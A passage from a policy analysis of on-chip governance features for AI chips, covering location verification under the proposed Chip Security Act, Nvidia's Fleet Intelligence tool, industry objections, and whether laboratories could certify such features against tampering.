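Ansari reviewed the literature on these features from 2022 to 2026 but did not build any of them. Ansari merged overlapping proposals into twenty mechanisms and rated how ready each one was. "Currently deployable" mechanisms have a working prototype or a commercial system. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no basic research. Those that "require R&D" are plausible but have no working prototype, and "speculative" ones have no clear route to one. Where sources disagreed, Ansari chose the more cautious rating. The table gives the ratings for the five mechanisms meant to monitor how people use chips.

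| Mechanism | Main limitation | Ansari's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' billing and usage records | Each company sees only its own customers | Currently deployable |
| Software that recognises AI training from power and network use | 95 per cent accurate in tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work | Currently deployable with cooperative customers; near-term against evasion |
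| Identity checks on cloud customers | A customer can split its work among several companies | Near-term |
| Monitoring a building's power use | Cannot distinguish AI training from other heavy computing | Currently deployable for rough detection; near-term for identifying AI work |
| Counting operations on the chip | No working prototype | Requires R&D |

The easier mechanisms all monitor the chip from outside, and most depend on a cloud company's cooperation. The only one inside the chip is also the least mature. Ansari finds that, across all twenty mechanisms, those that rival states would most need to check a treaty are the furthest from ready. Ansari also warns that governments can impose such features only while a few companies make nearly all the advanced chips, which may change before the research is finished.

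These ratings measure how close a mechanism is to working, not how easily a laboratory could verify it. Under Ansari's definition, a location check that worked once on an H100 could count as deployable even if nobody knew how often it was wrong.

The design of a chip's metering system can make certification easier or harder. Ansari describes a proposal by James Petrie to scatter thousands of tiny security blocks across a chip. Each block would hold an allowance of computation and would stop the circuits around it when the allowance ran out. With fewer than 40,000 transistors per block, 10,000 blocks would take up about half a per cent of an H100. An attacker would have to defeat a large number of blocks, but each would be exposed on the chip's surface without a sealed enclosure. A laboratory would therefore need to find out whether an attack on one block could easily be repeated on the rest.

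The flexHEG design does the same job with a single guarantee processor inside an enclosure. The laboratory would have only one boundary to attack, but a single successful attack would defeat the whole system. All the chip's data would pass through this processor, and Ansari notes that nobody has published how much this would slow the chip. Ansari prefers to use existing counters where data-centre operators cooperate, and to reserve the enclosed processor for cases that need more assurance.

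Petrie and colleagues are "confident that some variant" of flexHEG is technically feasible. They want the final version to resist tampering by states, but they expect early versions to compromise on security and to enforce only simpler rules. Their claim would be true even if the only feasible variant enforced one simple rule in a friendly data centre, so it gives BIS little reason to expect that the X1 could soon withstand tampering by a state-backed laboratory.

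### "New, untested, and potentially infeasible"

The Semiconductor Industry Association, the chip industry's main lobby group, which counts Nvidia as a member, doubts that even the simpler features are ready. In the *SIA Statement on Chip Security Act* (2026), its president, John Neuffer, opposed "blanket mandates for new, untested, and potentially infeasible on-chip mechanisms" and argued that hasty legislation could undermine global trust in American chips.

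The claim that this is "infeasible" is the weakest part of the objection, at least for location checks. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes Nvidia describing software-based location verification as "technically feasible to develop". It also argues that little would have to change, because chips already send data on temperature and power use to their makers or operators, and software could add location to that data.

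Representative Bill Foster, a former physicist who cosponsored the Chip Security Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives reacted to the bill's requirements with "yeah, of course we can do this", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The representatives put nothing in writing, and Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to confirm the conversation.

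Foster's account is credible because it matches what Nvidia has since done, although he is promoting the bill. The measures he discussed could include inspections and company statements as well as electronic checks, and it is unclear which of them Nvidia's staff considered easy. He also does not report them saying that a check would work against an owner who attacked the chip. His account is therefore evidence that Nvidia could build something that complied with the bill, but it has almost no bearing on whether a laboratory could certify it.

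The mechanisms are only partly new. Google already tracks the location of its own AI chips for security, according to two people quoted in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling to China with new bill*. But Google owns both the chips and the data centres, so it has no reason to deceive its tracking system. The technology is still new for tracking chips held by smugglers, who do have a reason to deceive it.

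"Untested" is the most persuasive of the three words. The H100 demonstrations had no published error rates, and the more detailed experiments on rented chips did not involve a dishonest operator. In July 2025 seven trade associations, including the SIA, objected that a demonstration under controlled conditions is little evidence that tens of millions of chips and servers could be tracked around the world. They also pointed out that some data centres have no internet connection, and that a Chinese company can use chips abroad without moving them.

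Supporters answer that the bill leaves the choice of method open. ASF and GeoComply expected Commerce to accept software, firmware or hardware, and possibly inspections. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund argues that periodic audits would cover offline data centres. This flexibility is a good answer to the charge that Congress is imposing unproven technology, especially since the June 2026 text lists audits and company statements as acceptable. But it does not make the electronic checks any better tested, and if most exporters chose audits, the evidence a laboratory needs might never accumulate.

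The industry is also divided. Six companies wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill, according to NBC News' *Bill that would mandate AI chip location tracking gains industry support*. They expected better verification to bring "faster export approvals" and access to new markets, much like the bargain in CNAS's conditional licensing. Neuffer expects the opposite effect on sales. The feature could raise or lower foreign buyers' trust in American chips, probably depending on what it can do to them and who has checked it.

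### What Nvidia's own tool adds

In a major change of position, Nvidia made its Fleet Intelligence software compulsory on 30 November 2026 for foreign companies that rent out AI chips. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’* that the tool covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and lets customers prove which chips they have and where. Nvidia will also keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

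Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026) reports that the tool is free, so its cost will not deter customers. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026) says the tool estimates location from server data and communication delays. Using delays would be an improvement, because Nvidia's published guide had described only locations that customers assign to their own machines. But these accounts do not give an error rate or mention an outside test.

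Three days later, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told senators he believed smugglers were taking computers with Nvidia chips into China (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). He had earlier said there was "no evidence" of diversion. In written testimony, he presented Fleet Intelligence as a way to help detect and prevent smuggling, but said no company could stop it alone (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*).

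Nvidia can hardly argue that location software is impractical now that it requires some of its customers to run it. Huang's modesty about the results seems justified, since the tool covers 100,000 chips, at most about one per cent of the tens of millions of chips and servers that the trade associations had in mind. So far, BIS has only Nvidia's account of how well the tool works.

### Would a governance feature make chips less secure?

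Some security experts accept that chip makers could build the features but think they should not. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy opposed the original bill, arguing that it would create new vulnerabilities in American chips. In August 2025, Nvidia's *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* made a similar case, arguing that kill switches and built-in backdoors "create single points of failure". The company did not object to optional software that users control, which it compared to the function that finds a lost phone.

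Nvidia also had a commercial reason to say this, since buyers may avoid a chip they suspect has a backdoor, whether or not it does. A few days earlier, China's internet regulator had summoned the company to explain suspected backdoors in its H20 chips.

Nvidia's main historical example is the Clipper Chip, which the US government promoted in the 1990s for encrypting phone calls. Each chip had a key that officials could obtain with legal authority. NIST published the standard and was to hold half of every key, with the Treasury Department holding the other half. The government invited outside cryptographers to examine the secret encryption algorithm, and they found no significant weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T Bell Laboratories, found a weakness in another part of the system. A checksum protected the field that gave officials access, but it was so short that a user could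 forge it in about 65,000 tries.

Blaze's discovery let the Clipper Chip's own user keep the encryption while shutting the government out. It did not let a stranger listen to the calls, so the case is a better warning about owners who defeat a governance feature than about outsiders who exploit one. It is also a warning to certifiers, because the experts had carefully examined one component and the flaw was in the system around it. A laboratory could make the same mistake if it certified the X1's security module and ignored the rest of the location check.

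The damage an outsider could do depends on the feature. A hacker who took over the X1's location server in Singapore could report false locations, but could not use the location check itself to stop the chips or read a customer's data. Some risk would remain, because any program that accepts messages from outside may contain a flaw, and a list of where the most valuable chips are would interest thieves.

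Operating licences are far more dangerous. If the X1 needed a new key every month, somebody who disabled the licence server could shut down ten thousand chips in Malaysia when their keys ran out. Nvidia's phrase "single points of failure" fits this case. Newsroom America reports that Foster plans to introduce a bill in 2027 that would require licences to operate advanced chips, so this risk may become more important.

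Supporters reply that the Chip Security Act does not require kill switches. CSIS notes that the original draft also required the Secretary of Commerce to ensure that the mechanisms did not introduce exploitable vulnerabilities. Even with that requirement, someone would have to look for the vulnerabilities, and the bill does not specify who.

Engineers can reduce the risk through design. Petrie and colleagues propose keeping the circuits that erase a chip's keys after tampering completely separate from the guarantee processor, so that nobody could trigger them over a network. A laboratory could check that separation much more easily than it could prove that complicated networked software had no flaws.

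A useful certificate for the X1 would therefore have to show BIS whether the owner can defeat the location check, and show the Malaysian operator whether the check gives anyone else a way into its computers. Laboratories have more practice testing for the second problem. If they tested for both, the certificate could help Nvidia respond to foreign buyers who suspect a backdoor.

### Can a laboratory vouch for resistance to attack?

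Outside experts have already certified a security module on a leading AI chip. Nvidia's H100 has a FIPS 140-3 Level 2 certificate, according to *NVIDIA FIPS Validates H100 Tensor Core GPU*, a page by Corsec, the consultancy that helped Nvidia obtain it. The certificate shows that data-centre AI chips are not too complex or too secret for the existing programme. But Level 2 only ensures that physical tampering leaves evidence, which may not deter an owner who never lets anyone inspect the chip.

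Researchers with physical access to servers have broken the confidential-computing protections of several major chip makers, which generally exclude such attacks from their threat models. BIS therefore should not treat a confidential-computing feature as proof that the X1's owner cannot obtain its key.

Secure chips for bank cards and passports face much harder tests, which are the best guide to what laboratories can establish. Under the Common Criteria, evaluators score the difficulty of each attack in points. To pass at the highest level, for attackers with "high" ability, a smart card must have no known attack that scores fewer than 31 points.

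There is no higher grade for attackers with the resources of a state. A government could spend years on an attack, buy hundreds of chips to destroy, steal the circuit diagrams or recruit an engineer at the factory. A laboratory with a budget and a deadline cannot reproduce all of that, so it cannot certify that a state would fail to break the chip.

Even the highest grade of certification does not guarantee that a chip is secure. In 2024 NinjaLab, a French security company, showed that someone with physical access could extract a signing key from a family of secure chips made by Infineon, using about $11,000 of equipment and a great deal of skill. The flaw had gone unnoticed for 14 years, through about 80 Common Criteria evaluations at the highest levels. One of the affected products was the YubiKey, a small device for logging in to computers, and its maker could not update the devices it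 had already sold.

This is a troubling precedent for the X1, whose location check also depends on a signing key. The 80 evaluations were probably not all done from scratch, since laboratories save time by reusing earlier results on the same component. BIS could ask for at least one evaluation that reuses no earlier results. The example is also encouraging in some ways, because few people had the skill to find the flaw and no such attack was publicly known for 14 years. Protection that lasts that long could be enough against ordinary smugglers for a chip with a useful life of about three years.

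Ansari distinguishes among attacks by commercial companies, well-funded non-state groups, and states. To address state attackers, Ansari argues that governance hardware should aim for tamper evidence rather than perfect resistance, which would change what a certificate covers. The model is the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors put seals and cameras on nuclear material so they can detect if a government takes it, even though a seal would not stop the government.

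This standard is much more realistic for a laboratory, which can test whether a seal or sensor reveals interference without having to rule out every conceivable attack. But the nuclear agency can send inspectors back to check its seals, whereas BIS could not check the seals on X1s that smugglers had already moved to an unknown building in China. It would have to notice that the chips had stopped responding or that their responses had become suspicious.

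Petrie and colleagues want more than this, because rival states would use their chips to check each other's compliance. They call for enclosures that resist "highly-motivated nation states", as well as an open design and supervised production. They also recognise that a component inside a larger system can be hard to certify. Militaries might put flexHEG chips in drones to prove how the drones were programmed, but Petrie and colleagues consider it very difficult to ensure that nobody could swap the chip out during a war. Laboratory tests of a chip could not show whether a drone would still be carrying it.

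Tamper evidence is the better target for export controls over the next few years. Most of the data centres and smugglers that BIS has to judge want to avoid discovery, and BIS can combine a modest certificate with inspections. Rival states that relied on the chips to enforce a treaty would need much stronger evidence than any existing certification can provide.

### How AI could help evaluators and attackers

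AI has changed what evaluators can expect to learn about software. In October 2026, Anthropic and its partner Theorem announced in *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* that Anthropic's model Claude had written proofs of security properties for 123 open-source software libraries, with every step formal enough for a computer to check. In some libraries, Claude first had to fix bugs that would have made the property false. Such proofs used to take a huge amount of expert work. Experts spent about 20 person-years verifying seL4, the small core of an operating system.

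None of this work concerned governance features, but the method should help with the X1's firmware. The X1's maker could try to prove that the firmware never copies the private key outside the security module, never signs the same challenge twice and never loads an older version. A laboratory could then check the proof by computer and spend its time examining the proof's assumptions, instead of searching the whole program for violations.

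Proofs would be most useful when the firmware changes. Petrie and colleagues suggest requiring an update every three months, which would mean about twelve versions in three years. A certification programme that takes months to validate each version could not keep up. If the maker supplied a new proof with every update, the certifier could quickly check that the important properties still held.

A proof covers only the property that somebody wrote down. The proofs for one library that Anthropic describes, for instance, apply only to inputs up to a set size. An error in stating the property can also make the proof worthless. A proof about firmware assumes the silicon is sound, so it would not show whether an owner could learn the key from the chip's radio emissions or by disturbing its power supply. Laboratories would still have to attack the hardware to find out.

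AI is also finding flaws much faster than companies can repair them. By mid-November 2026, researchers had recorded more than 100,000 software vulnerabilities for the year, over twice the total for 2025, according to Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* (2026). The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It also examined Anthropic's public list of flaws found by AI and counted 217 marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to the software's maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026).

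Most of those flaws are in ordinary software, and attackers have exploited only about 1.4 per cent of the year's total, but it would be surprising if chip firmware escaped the trend. A certificate for the X1 would then probably stay useful for less time than it would have a few years ago. If the chance of somebody finding a serious flaw in a certified design is 10 per cent each year, the chance that nobody finds one in three years is 73 per cent. If AI raised the yearly chance to 30 per cent, the three-year figure would fall to 34 per cent.

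Evaluators can also use the same tools before they issue the certificate. The maker could have AI search the X1's firmware for weeks, fix the flaws it found and submit the repaired version. An old design that nobody had searched this way would be a greater worry. BIS could reasonably require such a search, a short-lived certificate and a new review after every major improvement in the tools.

### What each side would accept

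The seven trade associations that oppose the Chip Security Act have made the clearest request for NIST's involvement. They want NIST to lead a feasibility review, with help from industry and universities, and to develop standards before Congress requires anything. They also want proof that a feature is secure and works at scale in real conditions. They have not promised to support a requirement that met these demands, and they regard one as a last resort after better funding for export enforcement. A long review would also suit companies that want no requirement. But if NIST published a standard and the X1 passed a large independent trial, the associations would find it hard to keep calling such features untested.

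Nvidia has said it will not accept hardware that lets somebody else disable a chip or secretly access it. It now accepts monitoring software that some of its customers must use, and Huang committed the company in his testimony to complying with whatever policy the government sets. He did not mention an outside laboratory or a standard for Fleet Intelligence in that testimony. A certificate for software would fit Nvidia's stated position much better than one that required new hardware.

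Supporters of the bill do not ask for as much technical proof. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund considers existing prototypes good enough to justify a requirement, and would let companies use audits where electronic checks cannot work. The supporters' arguments do not depend on certification, and a long wait for certificates would delay the checks they want. The six companies that endorsed the bill hope for quicker export approvals in return, so they would have a reason to pay for certificates if BIS approved certified chips faster.

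CNAS would accept different levels of protection for different buyers, and would start where attackers have the least money and the most to lose. Ansari would accept hardware that reliably reveals tampering, if someone is in a position to notice. Petrie and colleagues would accept early systems with weaker protection for limited purposes. But they say that before rival states rely on the chips, each must be able to inspect the design, follow the chips through the factory and satisfy itself that the other could not open the enclosure undetected.
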